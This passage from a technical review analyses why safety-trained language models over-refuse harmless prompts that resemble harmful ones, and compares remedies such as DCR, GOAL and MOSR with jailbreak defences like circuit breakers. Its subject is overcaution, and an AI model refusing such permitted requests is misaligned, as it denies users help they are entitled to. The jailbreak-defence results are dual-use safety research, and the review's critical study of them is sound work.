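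In their results, pseudo-harmful prompts were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the theory. By the same formula, training on 20,000 ordinary instructions, twenty times the number of refusals, should make the model more willing to answer pseudo-harmful prompts. A likely reason that refusal spreads anyway is that refusals are nearly all alike, so their effects add up, while helpful answers differ from one another.

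### Harmful gradients that pull the same way

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, study how these effects accumulate and why a model still refuses pseudo-harmful prompts after a developer has trained it to answer some of them. In the toy model, training on one answered prompt would lower the "how to kill" parameter and leave the other unchanged. In practice, adding answered XSTest prompts to the refusal training helped only slightly on most of the test sets that Lu and colleagues used.

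Chen and colleagues computed gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat for 1,200 each of harmful, pseudo-harmful and ordinary prompts. The gradients of harmful prompts paired with refusals were very similar to one another, and most of their combined strength lay in a few shared directions. The gradients of ordinary and pseudo-harmful prompts paired with helpful answers were more scattered. Pairing the pseudo-harmful prompts with refusals instead made their gradients more similar to those of the harmful prompts.

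To see why this matters, take a pseudo-harmful prompt x′ and let m be the model's preference for refusing it:

m = log P(refusal | x′) − log P(helpful answer | x′).

A training step on harmful prompts changes m by approximately

η (g_refuse − g_answer) · ḡ,

where ḡ is the average harmful gradient, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and for answering x′. Suppose the product with ḡ is 0.8 for refusing and 0.3 for answering. A step of size 0.1 then raises m by 0.05, although the step used no pseudo-harmful prompt at all.

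Chen and colleagues tested this on 200 new pseudo-harmful prompts in Gemma-7B-it and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They split the change in m into a part within the shared directions and a remainder. In 70% to 84% of cases, the shared part pushed towards refusal and was larger than the remainder, which guarantees that a small enough step raises m. If the direction of the push were random, this could happen in at most half of cases, so the push towards refusal seems consistent.

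The pull explains much less about which prompts are most at risk. Chen and colleagues compared the predicted change in m with the actual change after one step and found a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.37. The formula should be almost exact for a tiny step, so the step size, rounding errors or something else must account for most of the differences between prompts.

Other training examples can also outweigh the pull from harmful prompts. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on harmful, ordinary and pseudo-harmful prompts, each paired with a correct answer, the average m on new pseudo-harmful prompts fell from between 0.16 and 0.22 to about −0.09, so on average the models went from preferring refusal to preferring the helpful answer. The pull may explain some of the remaining refusals, but Chen and colleagues don't claim it is the only cause.

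### What the plots of layer 13 can show

Chen and colleagues also plotted the hidden states of 300 harmful and 300 pseudo-harmful prompts at different layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two groups are visibly separate at layer 13 and increasingly overlap in deeper layers. The 13-billion-parameter version shows the same pattern, with separate groups at layer 14. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first keeps the information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, then becomes more conservative in later layers.

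These plots reduce the 4,096 numbers in each hidden state to two using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most, without using labels for which prompts are harmful. If two groups are separate on the plot, they are also separate in the full space, because the plot's coordinates are computed from that space. Overlap on the plot is much weaker evidence that the groups overlap in the full space, since a third direction can still separate them perfectly, just as two flocks of birds flying at different heights can cast overlapping shadows. In the deeper layers, the two directions of greatest variation may have more to do with topic than with harm.

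Even the clear separation at layer 13 may partly reflect differences in style, because the pseudo-harmful prompts came from PHTest and OR-Bench and the harmful ones from three other collections. The overlap in later layers could be a result of refusal rather than its cause. Before any further training, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered only 26% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. It was about to refuse many prompts of both kinds, and hidden states are likely to be similar just before similar answers.

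Lu and colleagues found harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts from XSTest hard to separate at any layer. They used k-means, which sorts points into clusters without using their labels. The two clusters matched the labels less than 76% of the time, while putting every prompt in the larger class would score 55%. But k-means follows the most prominent differences between points, which may not be the ones that matter for harm. A better test would be to train a classifier on the full hidden states at each layer and try it on prompts from other collections. Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that such a classifier might succeed, since they could still identify most wrongly refused prompts as harmless from the hidden state at the end of the request.

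### Harmless phrases as refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in the training data. One of its examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but the prompt also mentions creating a video and endorsing a product, and opens with "Can you help me". Training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model can learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts too. The paper calls these parts refusal triggers.

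To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training prompt and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version at three levels, moving further from the original each time. At the last level, the filing cabinet example was just a general question about obtaining documents from an office, with no mention of the cabinet.

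The table gives the share of these harmless prompts that two models refused before and after refusal training. The Llama 3 model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused anything. Llama 2's training placed the start of a compliant answer before each refusal. In both cases, the loss weighted ordinary prompts four times as heavily as harmful ones.

| Harmless prompt | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
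|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, the rest kept | 4% | 71% | 22% | 67% |
| Same content in other words | 3% | 71% | 17% | 66% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3% | 64% | 15% | 62% |
| Any number of details dropped | 2% | 45% | 3% | 32% |

Refusals became less common as the prompts became less similar to the training data. The Llama 3 results are more convincing because that model refused almost none of the prompts beforehand. Llama 2 already refused the versions closer to the training data more often, so some of them probably sounded more suspicious from the start. In a separate test on everyday requests, Xue and colleagues found that refused requests had hidden states closer to those of refusal triggers than answered requests did.

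To remedy this, they trained the model to answer the triggers, using 248 harmless examples generated from the harmful prompts in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. These are the results for Llama 3, with refusals and successful attacks both detected by keywords.

| Llama 3, uncensored version | Before refusal training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus 248 trigger examples |
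|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refuses harmless JailbreakBench prompts | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refuses school maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refuses database questions (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Refuses hard OR-Bench prompts | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Answers harmful prompts (SorryBench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| Answers harmful prompts (HEx-PHI) | 85% | 0% | 2% |

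The 248 examples prevented many refusals but made the models slightly less safe. Qwen2.5-7B improved less on harmless JailbreakBench prompts, where refusals fell only from 90% to 75%. In these supervised fine-tuning tests, neither model refused less often than its original version on any of the five harmless sets, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original model's level.

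Refusal triggers alone can't easily explain why the Alpaca-trained model refused 96% of school maths problems. These problems have little in common with requests for fake testimonials or stolen documents, yet the model refused them more often than everyday requests. The keyword filter doesn't explain the result either, since it found no refusals of maths problems before training. More plausibly, the model learned a shortcut based on style. When the safe and harmful prompts aren't matched in style, the model can lower its loss by answering whatever looks like Alpaca and refusing the rest. The trigger examples block this shortcut because they are harmless but otherwise resemble the harmful prompts.

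Two further results fit this interpretation. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from the more distant rewordings, Llama 3 refused 55% to 60% of everyday requests, about as many as with Alpaca. Close matches to the harmful prompts therefore seem to matter more than harmless examples in general. They also trained Llama 3 by reinforcement learning, which uses a rule to reward the model's own answers instead of training it to imitate given ones. With Alpaca as the harmless data, it refused no maths problems and only 7% of everyday requests, but still refused 98% of hard OR-Bench prompts. Trigger examples reduced the OR-Bench refusal rate to 57%, while the share of SorryBench prompts that succeeded rose from 8% to 25%.

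### Telling the explanations apart

In all three explanations, refusal spreads to prompts the model treats as similar to harmful ones, and ordinary helpful examples are a poor defence because they are too different from the prompts at risk. The three could describe a single process. The words "how to kill" may give the neighbour question and the Python question similar gradients, and the repeated apology may make those gradients add up.

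Lu and colleagues trace the refusal of harmless prompts to pretraining, which implies that the developer should change how the model represents prompts before teaching it to refuse. Chen and colleagues put more weight on refusal training, when many similar gradients change the model in the same direction. If Xue and colleagues are right, the particular harmful prompts in the training set largely determine which harmless ones the model will refuse.

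An experiment could test whether refusal triggers or a general pull towards refusal matters more. A developer could train one copy of a model to refuse burglary requests set in offices and another to refuse burglary requests set on boats, using the same refusals for both. If refusal triggers matter most, the first copy should refuse more harmless questions about offices and the second more about boats. If both refuse much the same harmless questions, a general pull is more likely. One result from Chen and colleagues supports the general pull: when they extracted the shared gradient directions from two other collections of harmful prompts, their training method worked about as well as before.

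The developer could use the same two copies to test the gradient explanation. They would measure gradient similarity before refusal training and check whether it predicts which harmless prompts each copy later refuses, especially prompts that share no obvious words with the harmful ones. Varying the wording of the refusals would show how much of the spread comes from repeating the same apology. Pairing ordinary prompts with the same refusals, a control that Chen and colleagues also use, helps separate the effect of the apology from that of the harmful prompt.

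### Does training against jailbreaks add to over-refusal?

Contrastive training against jailbreaks can also make a model refuse harmless prompts, even though it doesn't teach refusals by imitation. If a pseudo-harmful prompt has hidden states close to those of harmful prompts, a loss that moves the harmful states may move its states too.

Zou and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, before and after adding circuit breakers.

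| Refusal rate on WildChat | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 6.2% |

After training, Llama 3 refused nearly three times as often, or about four more requests in every hundred, even though the training included XSTest prompts as examples whose representations should stay in place. This increase was almost invisible in general ability scores. Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3.

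The extra refusals did come with considerable protection. Zou and colleagues also left the model unchanged and trained a classifier to stop any answer whose hidden states looked harmful. They set it to refuse about as many WildChat requests as the circuit-breaker model did. Averaged over plain requests and four attacks, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 6.8% of the time with the better of two classifiers and 3.1% with circuit breakers.

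Refusals are also not the only problem for users. In tests by Wertheizer and colleagues, Llama 3 with circuit breakers garbled most of its replies to harmless OR-Bench prompts. OR-Bench contains only prompts chosen to look harmful, which are the ones most at risk, and the figures for WildChat are much lower.

The general ability tests by Simko and colleagues don't establish whether the triplet loss makes a model refuse more harmless prompts, because such scores can hold steady while refusals rise, as the circuit-breaker results show. The most direct evidence again comes from Wertheizer and colleagues, but their tests counted garbled replies, not refusals.

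Two features of the triplet loss give reason to expect some over-refusal. Its benign samples are ordinary UltraChat conversations, so nothing in the training specifically protects harmless prompts that look harmful. It also moves harmful representations at layers 20 to 31, where harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts are hard to tell apart if Llama 3 resembles Llama 2 in this respect. By the same reasoning, circuit breaking should cause less over-refusal, because it protects XSTest prompts and acts at layers 10 and 20. In the tests by Wertheizer and colleagues, this was true for Mistral but not for Llama 3.

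A model can become more resistant to jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests. Chua and colleagues' training method reduced successful attacks and also slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests.

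## Training that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them

If a model starts refusing pseudo-harmful prompts because it treats them much like harmful ones, a developer can try to train it to separate the two before teaching it to refuse. Lu and colleagues do this with discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), which adds a short contrastive stage before ordinary refusal training. They hope the model will then learn to refuse "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" but still answer "How do I break into publishing?"

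The contrastive stage uses 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from XSTest, and 500 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, a large collection of chatbot conversations. At a middle layer, the loss pulls together the hidden states of prompts from the same group and pushes apart those of prompts from different groups. The developer freezes all later layers, so only the earlier part of the model changes. A small extra loss term trains the model on ordinary text prediction to limit damage to its general abilities.

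After two or three passes through these prompts, the model goes through standard refusal training on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 new harmful prompts paired with refusals. This stage leaves out the pseudo-harmful prompts, so DCR never shows the model an answer to them. The contrastive stage takes less than a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for refusal training. On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it needs more memory than refusal training (roughly 80 GB versus 50 GB) because it adjusts the original parameters rather than a LoRA correction.

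The two groups come from different collections, so the model could lower the loss by learning to recognise the style of XSTest. One test by Lu and colleagues is evidence against this. XSTest also contains 300 harmful prompts written in the same style as the harmless ones, and DCR doesn't train on them. During refusal training, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to refuse these harmful prompts while still answering the harmless ones, whereas a model that had learned only the style would have treated both alike.

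### Circle loss

The triplet loss compares two distances and stops once they differ by a margin. Circle loss, which came out of computer vision in 2020, sets a target for each pair separately. With a margin m of 0.25, prompts from different groups should have a cosine similarity below 0.25, and prompts from the same group should have one above 0.75. For a given anchor, the loss is

L = log [ 1 + Σₙ exp(γ αₙ (sₙ − m)) · Σₚ exp(−γ αₚ (sₚ − 1 + m)) ].

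Here sₙ is the anchor's similarity to a negative, sₚ is its similarity to a positive, and γ is a scale that Lu and colleagues set to 16. The weight αₙ = max(0, sₙ + m) grows as the negative becomes more similar to the anchor, and αₚ = max(0, 1 + m − sₚ) grows as the positive becomes less similar.

Suppose the anchor is the burglary question. The table follows four harmless prompts through the negative half of the formula.

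| Similarity to the anchor | Weight αₙ | Distance above the target | Exponent | Amount added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 11.96 | about 156,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 4.76 | about 117 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.44 | about 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.84 | about 0.4 |

Almost the whole push goes to the prompt with a similarity of 0.9, so circle loss focuses on the hard negatives already in each batch, without the attack that Simko and colleagues use to generate them. Most of this emphasis comes from the exponential. With every weight fixed at 1, the exponents for the pairs at 0.9 and 0.3 would be 10.4 and 0.8, which makes the first pair's exponential about 15,000 times as large as the second's. The adaptive weights widen the gap further.

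The formula above uses the weights that Chen and colleagues give. The appendix by Lu and colleagues has a slightly different version, αₙ = max(0, sₙ − m), which would make the two exponents 6.76 and 0.04 and ignore any negative pair already below its target. The hardest pair dominates in both versions.

### From hidden states to gradients

Circle loss changes hidden states, but refusal spreads through gradients. To connect the two, Lu and colleagues state a bound on K, the gradient similarity between prompts x and x′. With the later layers frozen, it reads

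‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c · h′ᵀQh + r,

where h and h′ are the hidden states of the two prompts at the chosen layer, Q is a matrix that gives some directions more weight than others, c limits how strongly the later layers can react, and r is a small remainder. If the bound holds, lowering the weighted similarity h′ᵀQh lowers the ceiling on K.

The bound rests on four assumptions. First, the later layers must not respond too strongly to small changes in the hidden state. Second, the gradients of the earlier layers must be close to a linear function of the hidden state. Third, the later layers must stay frozen or barely change during the contrastive stage. For the fourth assumption, the main text limits the size of the hidden states, while the proof limits how much the later layers' own parameters affect the output. The bound depends most on the linearity assumption, which is a strong one for a network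 with a dozen or more nonlinear layers below the chosen point.

The printed proof also has an error. Its earlier steps show that K is at most c times the product of two sizes, one for each prompt. It then notes that this product is no larger than a certain average, and that the average is no smaller than h′ᵀQh. It concludes that the product is no larger than h′ᵀQh, which doesn't follow. For example, if Q weights all directions equally and the hidden states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the product is 1 and h′ᵀQh is 0. The bound from the earlier steps is valid, but it depends on the size of each hidden state, and increasing the angle between them doesn't change it.

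Another gap is that Circle loss lowers the plain similarity of two hidden states, while the bound requires lowering their similarity weighted by Q. Lowering the first can raise the second even when Q is mild, although Lu and colleagues argue that both fall together unless Q is "highly pathological". Suppose Q weights the first direction three times as much as the second, and h is (1, 1). If training moves h′ from (0, 1) to (1, −1), the plain product falls from 1 to 0 while the weighted product rises from 1 to 2.

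So the theory is best read as motivation for DCR, and the evidence for the method comes from measurements. Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 prompts of each kind before and after the contrastive stage. The similarity between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts fell substantially, while the other similarities changed only slightly. The 25 pseudo-harmful prompts came from XSTest and were in the training set, so the result is less surprising than it would be for new prompts. The measurements were also taken before refusal training, which may change the later layers again.

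### What DCR gains and what it costs

Lu and colleagues compare DCR with refusal training alone and with refusal training that includes the XSTest prompts as ordinary examples to answer. All three methods start from base models, which have had no chat or safety training.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, refusal training | With XSTest prompts added | DCR | Llama 3 8B, refusal training | With XSTest prompts added | DCR |
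|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers XSTest | 66% | 74% | 93% | 79% | 84% | 93% |
| Answers CoCoNot | 87% | 89% | 96% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Answers OR-Bench | 34% | 53% | 71% | 59% | 59% | 85% |
| Answers OKTest | 87% | 85% | 94% | 89% | 87% | 92% |
| Answers PHTest | 80% | 83% | 91% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe replies to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| OpenBookQA accuracy | 47% | 47% | 44% | 45% | 45% | 39% |
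| Answer-quality win rate | 50% | 49.9% | 45.8% | 50% | 49.7% | 46% |

The XSTest row is not a held-out test. Among the other rows, the most impressive result is on OR-Bench, where DCR doubles Qwen's compliance and raises Llama's by 26 points but lowers safety by one or two points.

DCR lowers some scores for general ability. Llama's accuracy falls by six points on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science. On ARC-Challenge, a harder science test, Llama loses five points but Qwen gains eight. The win rate in the last row is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o-mini preferred a model's answer to that of the model with refusal training alone. DCR's win rate was 46%, so its answers were slightly worse on average.

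More contrastive training makes the trade sharper. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for five passes instead of three, compliance on OKTest rose from 86% to 90% and on PHTest from 86% to 90%. But accuracy on the easier ARC test fell from 75% to 70%, and the win rate from 51.8% to 44.3%. The mix of prompts matters too. With equal numbers of harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts, PHTest compliance was 80%, and with five harmful prompts for each pseudo-harmful one it was 82%. The 2:1 mix gave 86%. (The paper gives this model's OR-Bench compliance as 83% in two tables and 93% in two others. The lower figure is probably right, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both judged it to be 80%.)

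Methods that steer a finished model without further training can match DCR on single tests but do worse on others, while DCR does well on all of them. One such method, Surgical, removes a "false refusal" direction from the hidden states. It also reached 71% on OR-Bench with Qwen2.5-7B, but its answer-quality win rate was only 35.7%. Another, SCANS, reached 86% on OR-Bench with Llama 3, but its safety was 88% and its OKTest compliance 80%.

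### Removing the refusal component from gradients

Chen and colleagues combine a contrastive loss with a direct change to the gradients. Their method, gradient orthogonalization with contrastive learning (GOAL), fine-tunes chat models that already refuse harmful requests. It uses 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary instructions and 100 pseudo-harmful prompts with helpful answers.

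Before training, GOAL computes the gradient for each harmful example and finds the ten directions that account for most of their combined strength. During training, it removes from every pseudo-harmful gradient g the part Pg that lies along those directions:

g̃ = g − Pg.

If the only refusal direction were (1, 0), a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) would become (0, 0.8). The gradients for harmful and ordinary prompts do not change.

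The method weakens the training signal from prompts that the model should learn to answer, because a step towards the helpful answer can raise the log probability of a refusal even more. Suppose that, along one refusal direction, the gradient for the helpful answer has size 0.3 and the gradient for a refusal has size 0.8, with the same sign. A step along the helpful gradient then raises the log probability of the helpful answer in proportion to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and that of the refusal in proportion to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The model then leans further towards refusal, so it's better to leave this part of the step out. Chen and colleagues found that this condition held for 70% to 76% of new pseudo-harmful prompts. For the rest, the argument doesn't show that the projection helps.

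Two simpler alternatives did worse. Halving the weight of the harmful examples in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised compliance on most tests, but its safety score on JailbreakBench fell from 96% to 86%. Removing only the average harmful gradient raised average compliance from 85.5% with plain SFT to 86.2%, little more than a third of the gain from the full projection, which removes ten directions and reached 87.4%.

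The contrastive part of GOAL is a Circle loss between harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts. Unlike DCR's contrastive loss, it acts on the last layer and runs at the same time as the supervised training. The loss compares each prompt's representation with up to 64 recent ones of each kind, because a batch of four would contain too few pairs. GOAL trains LoRA adapters only in a block of middle layers, such as layers 12 to 22 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training takes about nine and a half minutes, no longer than SFT, but finding the refusal directions beforehand adds two minutes.

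### What the contrast adds in GOAL

Chen and colleagues also trained versions with only the contrast or only the projection. The table shows average compliance on new prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench, PHTest, OKTest and CoCoNot, as judged by GPT-5.1. ACTOR is an alternative method described below.

| Average compliance | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 71.7% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
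| SFT on the 500 examples | 76.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| DCR | 77.4% | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| ACTOR | 79.9% | 88.4% | 83.6% |
| SFT with the contrast only | 80.6% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| SFT with the projection only | 82.8% | 87.4% | 86.8% |
| GOAL (both) | 85.7% | 90.9% | 89.7% |

The contrast clearly helps Gemma, adding 3 to 7 points on each of the five tests. It does little for the Llama 2 models on most tests. Compared with SFT, scores for the 7-billion-parameter version range from 1 point lower to 3 points higher. For the 13-billion-parameter version, OR-Bench compliance rises by 7 points, OKTest falls by 2, and the other three hardly change. When Chen and colleagues repeated plain SFT with five random seeds, the standard deviation on each test was between half a point and one point, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

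The contrast seems more useful when added to the projection, where it gains about 3 points on average in all three models. In Llama 2 7B, the two together gain more than the sum of their separate gains. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that contrasting hidden states does not stop the harmful gradients from pulling the model towards refusal, and the projection blocks part of that pull.

GOAL kept safety close to the original models' level. On JailbreakBench, Gemma went from 90% to 97%, Llama 2 7B stayed at 96%, and Llama 2 13B went from 96% to 97%. Three human raters read replies from Llama 2 7B to 200 pseudo-harmful prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They classed 21.5% of the SFT replies and 10% of the GOAL replies as refusals. Of the GOAL replies, 76% were not refusals and scored at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness, compared with 66.5% of the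 SFT replies.

### Why DCR does worse in the second study

In the study by Chen and colleagues, DCR did worse than plain SFT on four of the five tests with Llama 2 13B. On OKTest, for example, compliance was 91% with DCR and 94% with SFT. DCR did better only on OR-Bench, with 62% against 59%. It also lowered the model's OpenBookQA accuracy from 35% before training to 31%. In the original study, which differed from this one in several ways, DCR beat SFT with added pseudo-harmful prompts on every test and every model.

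The method of counting refusals is unlikely to explain the reversal. Lu and colleagues used a keyword filter, but when they rechecked Qwen2.5-1.5B with GPT-5.1 as the judge, DCR still did much better than SFT with the added prompts on all five tests.

The training data is a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues drew 250 pseudo-harmful prompts for DCR's contrastive stage from OR-Bench, XSTest and PHTest, and kept DCR's other settings. If those settings include the original second stage, DCR was trained on 1,000 refusals and no answers to pseudo-harmful prompts. The SFT model was trained on 200 refusals and 100 such answers. Those answers made up a fifth of its training set, whereas XSTest prompts made up about 1% of the examples in the study by Lu and colleagues. SFT was therefore a much stronger baseline in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

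About 62 of DCR's contrastive prompts, a quarter of the total, came from XSTest. XSTest has only 250 pseudo-harmful prompts, and the later study tested on 225 of them, so at least 37 of DCR's prompts must also have been in the test. This overlap would have helped DCR, so it can't explain the poor result.

The choice of layer may also have affected the result. DCR's original settings use layer 13 for the Qwen models and layer 15 for Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 13B is deeper, with 40 layers, so the same layer number falls much earlier in it, and the account of the DCR run doesn't state which layer was used. In the plots by Chen and colleagues, the two kinds of prompt are already separate at layer 14 of this model, so contrastive training around that layer might have added little separation.

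The starting models may also matter. DCR is meant to prepare a base model for its first refusal training, but Llama 2 Chat had already been trained to refuse. The 13-billion-parameter version answered only 20% of the OR-Bench prompts before any further training. Separating the hidden states at that stage doesn't undo refusals that the later layers already produce, while training on helpful answers does so directly. Gemma was also a chat model, but it answered 62% of the OR-Bench prompts at the outset, and DCR beat SFT on four of the five tests with it. These results fit the idea that contrastive training helps less once refusal is well established, though three models are too few to confirm it.

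The starting model and the second-stage data seem the most likely causes, but the study changed both at once. Running DCR on the base version of Llama 2 13B, with the same 100 answered prompts in its refusal training, would largely separate their effects.

### Going easier on harmful samples that look harmless

The same problem arises when the aim is to stop jailbreaks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (November 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduce MOSR, which modifies circuit breaking so that it does less damage to how the model handles pseudo-harmful prompts.

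They first looked at how models represent such prompts. A classifier trained on the hidden states of jailbreaks and everyday instructions classified most OR-Bench prompts as harmful. They also used the logit lens on Llama 3 8B to see which words its hidden states were leading towards. Everyday instructions led to words like "sure" and "glad", harmful ones to "sorry" and "unfortunately", and OR-Bench prompts to a mixture. The classifier may partly have learned differences in style, but the mixture of words suggests a real conflict between complying and refusing.

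Circuit breaking pushes every harmful sample away from its old representation with equal force. MOSR pushes less hard on samples that resemble pseudo-harmful prompts. It averages the representations of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, measures each harmful sample's cosine similarity s to that average, and gives sample i in a batch the weight

wᵢ = exp(−sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/T).

With T set to 1, two harmful samples with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 would get weights of 0.35 and 0.65. Circle loss does the reverse, giving the most weight to the most confusable pairs, because it can move both samples in a pair apart. MOSR moves only the harmful sample, and a strong push on a borderline one might also move harmless samples near it.

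As printed, MOSR's formula also shrinks the whole harmful term, because the weights in a batch add up to 1, while in unweighted training each sample has a weight of 1. Some of the drop in refusals may come from this overall reduction rather than from down-weighting the right samples.

The other half of MOSR changes the refusals that circuit breaking trains the model to preserve. It inserts the first ten or so tokens of a harmful answer before each one, so that the model relies less on refusing at the first word.

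Zhang and colleagues compared MOSR with other defences. The table shows attack success averaged over several text attacks, and refusals averaged over PHTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject, another set of pseudo-harmful prompts.

| | Llama 3 8B, attack success | Llama 3 8B, refusals | Mistral 7B, attack success | Mistral 7B, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.7% | 40.3% | 46.1% | 13.5% |
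| Circuit breaking | 7.5% | 45.2% | 9.3% | 37.5% |
| RepBend | 5.5% | 76.0% | 4.0% | 81.1% |
| X-Boundary | 11.3% | 41.8% | 11.0% | 27.4% |
| MOSR | 8.6% | 25.4% | 12.2% | 21.0% |

With Llama 3, MOSR scored about one point lower on protection than circuit breaking but refused far fewer harmless prompts, fewer even than the original model. Refusals also fell on FalseReject, from 44% to 25%, so the improvement isn't limited to the collection that supplied the 1,000 prompts. They did not fall on PHTest, where the rate was 11% before and 12% after. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

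On Mistral, the smaller increase in refusals came with a greater loss of safety. In a separate test of the method's two parts, adding both to a defence without them lowered OR-Bench refusals from 50% to 28%, but raised the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests from 11% to 23%. Zhang and colleagues rank defences by the plain average of attack success and refusals, and suggest giving safety a weight of 0.7 to 0.9 in high-risk uses. At 0.9, circuit breaking would rank above MOSR on Mistral. On Qwen2.5-7B, circuit breaking, X-Boundary and MOSR all left both rates within about 1.5 percentage points of the original model's, so those results don't test the trade-off.

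### Moving the harmless prompts instead

X-Boundary, another method from 2025, treats harmful samples in the usual way, but its loss also moves pseudo-harmful ones away from the representations that lead to refusal, according to Zhang and colleagues. In their tests on Mistral, its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 10 percentage points lower than circuit breaking's, but it gave slightly less protection. On Llama 3, its refusal rate was 3 points lower, but it lost most of the protection, with attacks succeeding 11.3% of the time, compared with 13.7% for the undefended model. These figures come from a rival group's rerun, and X-Boundary's developers might have tuned it better.

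ACTOR, which Mahavir Dabas and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses only over-refusal and doesn't defend against jailbreaks. It fine-tunes a single layer of a chat model to suppress the components of the hidden state that trigger a refusal. Chen and colleagues retrained it on their own 500 examples. With ACTOR, Gemma answered about 4 percentage points more of the pseudo-harmful prompts than with SFT, Llama 2 7B answered about 3 points more, and Llama 2 13B answered about as many. Safety suffered mainly in Gemma, which scored 88% on JailbreakBench, compared with 96% for SFT and 90% for the original model. Training a single layer takes little compute, but weakening whatever triggers refusal also seems to let some harmful requests through when the model is less reliable at recognising harm.

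### The added prompts or the loss?

All these methods use pseudo-harmful prompts that the standard training lacks, so part of their benefit may come from the prompts rather than the loss. If adding a few hundred of these prompts, with answers, to the SFT data gives the same result, a developer doesn't need a contrastive loss.

Lu and colleagues' results favour the contrastive stage. On the four tests that supplied no training prompts, DCR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average compliance by 16 points over refusal training alone. Adding the XSTest prompts to SFT raised it by 5.5 points, about a third as much. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, DCR raised compliance by 10 or 11 points, while adding the prompts to SFT did not raise it. By this measure, the contrastive stage accounts for between two thirds and all of the benefit. But that stage also uses 500 extra harmful prompts and adjusts the model's original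 parameters, so the contrastive loss itself may account for slightly less.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In both Llama 2 models, SFT on the 500 examples accounted for about four fifths of GOAL's total gain over the original chat model. The contrast accounted for 3% to 4% of that gain when added to SFT alone, and 10% to 12% when added after the projection. In Gemma, SFT accounted for just under a third of the gain, and the contrast accounted for between a fifth and a third. SFT's share also includes the effect of the 200 ordinary instructions and the 200 refusals, which can't be separated from the effect of the pseudo-harmful prompts because the comparison has no version without those prompts.

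Dilution can explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. One mixed the XSTest prompts with 21,000 other examples, while in the other, one example in five was a pseudo-harmful prompt. Xue and colleagues' results are also consistent with this explanation, since training on 248 well-matched harmless examples sharply reduced refusals without a contrastive loss. A fair test of DCR would train the competing method on the same 250 prompts with good answers, repeated often enough to make up a fifth of the training set.

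MOSR uses the 1,000 OR-Bench prompts only to help set the weights and never trains the model on them. On Llama 3, the weighting alone lowered OR-Bench refusals from 75% to 55%, the harmful openings alone lowered them to 68%, and the two together lowered them to 42%. The ablation does not include the simplest use of the same prompts, which is adding them to the samples whose representations circuit breaking preserves.

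## Comparison with preference-based safety tuning

Preference-based tuning also trains a model by comparison, but it compares two answers to the same prompt, while the methods described so far compare prompts or their hidden states.

### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores should predict the choices through the formula

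P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

If a refusal of the burglary question scores 2 and a set of burglary instructions scores 0, the formula predicts that people will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that score highly. A penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a frozen copy of the model, limits how far the model's outputs can move from the copy's.

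*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that needs no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward r, the model that does best under the RLHF objective is

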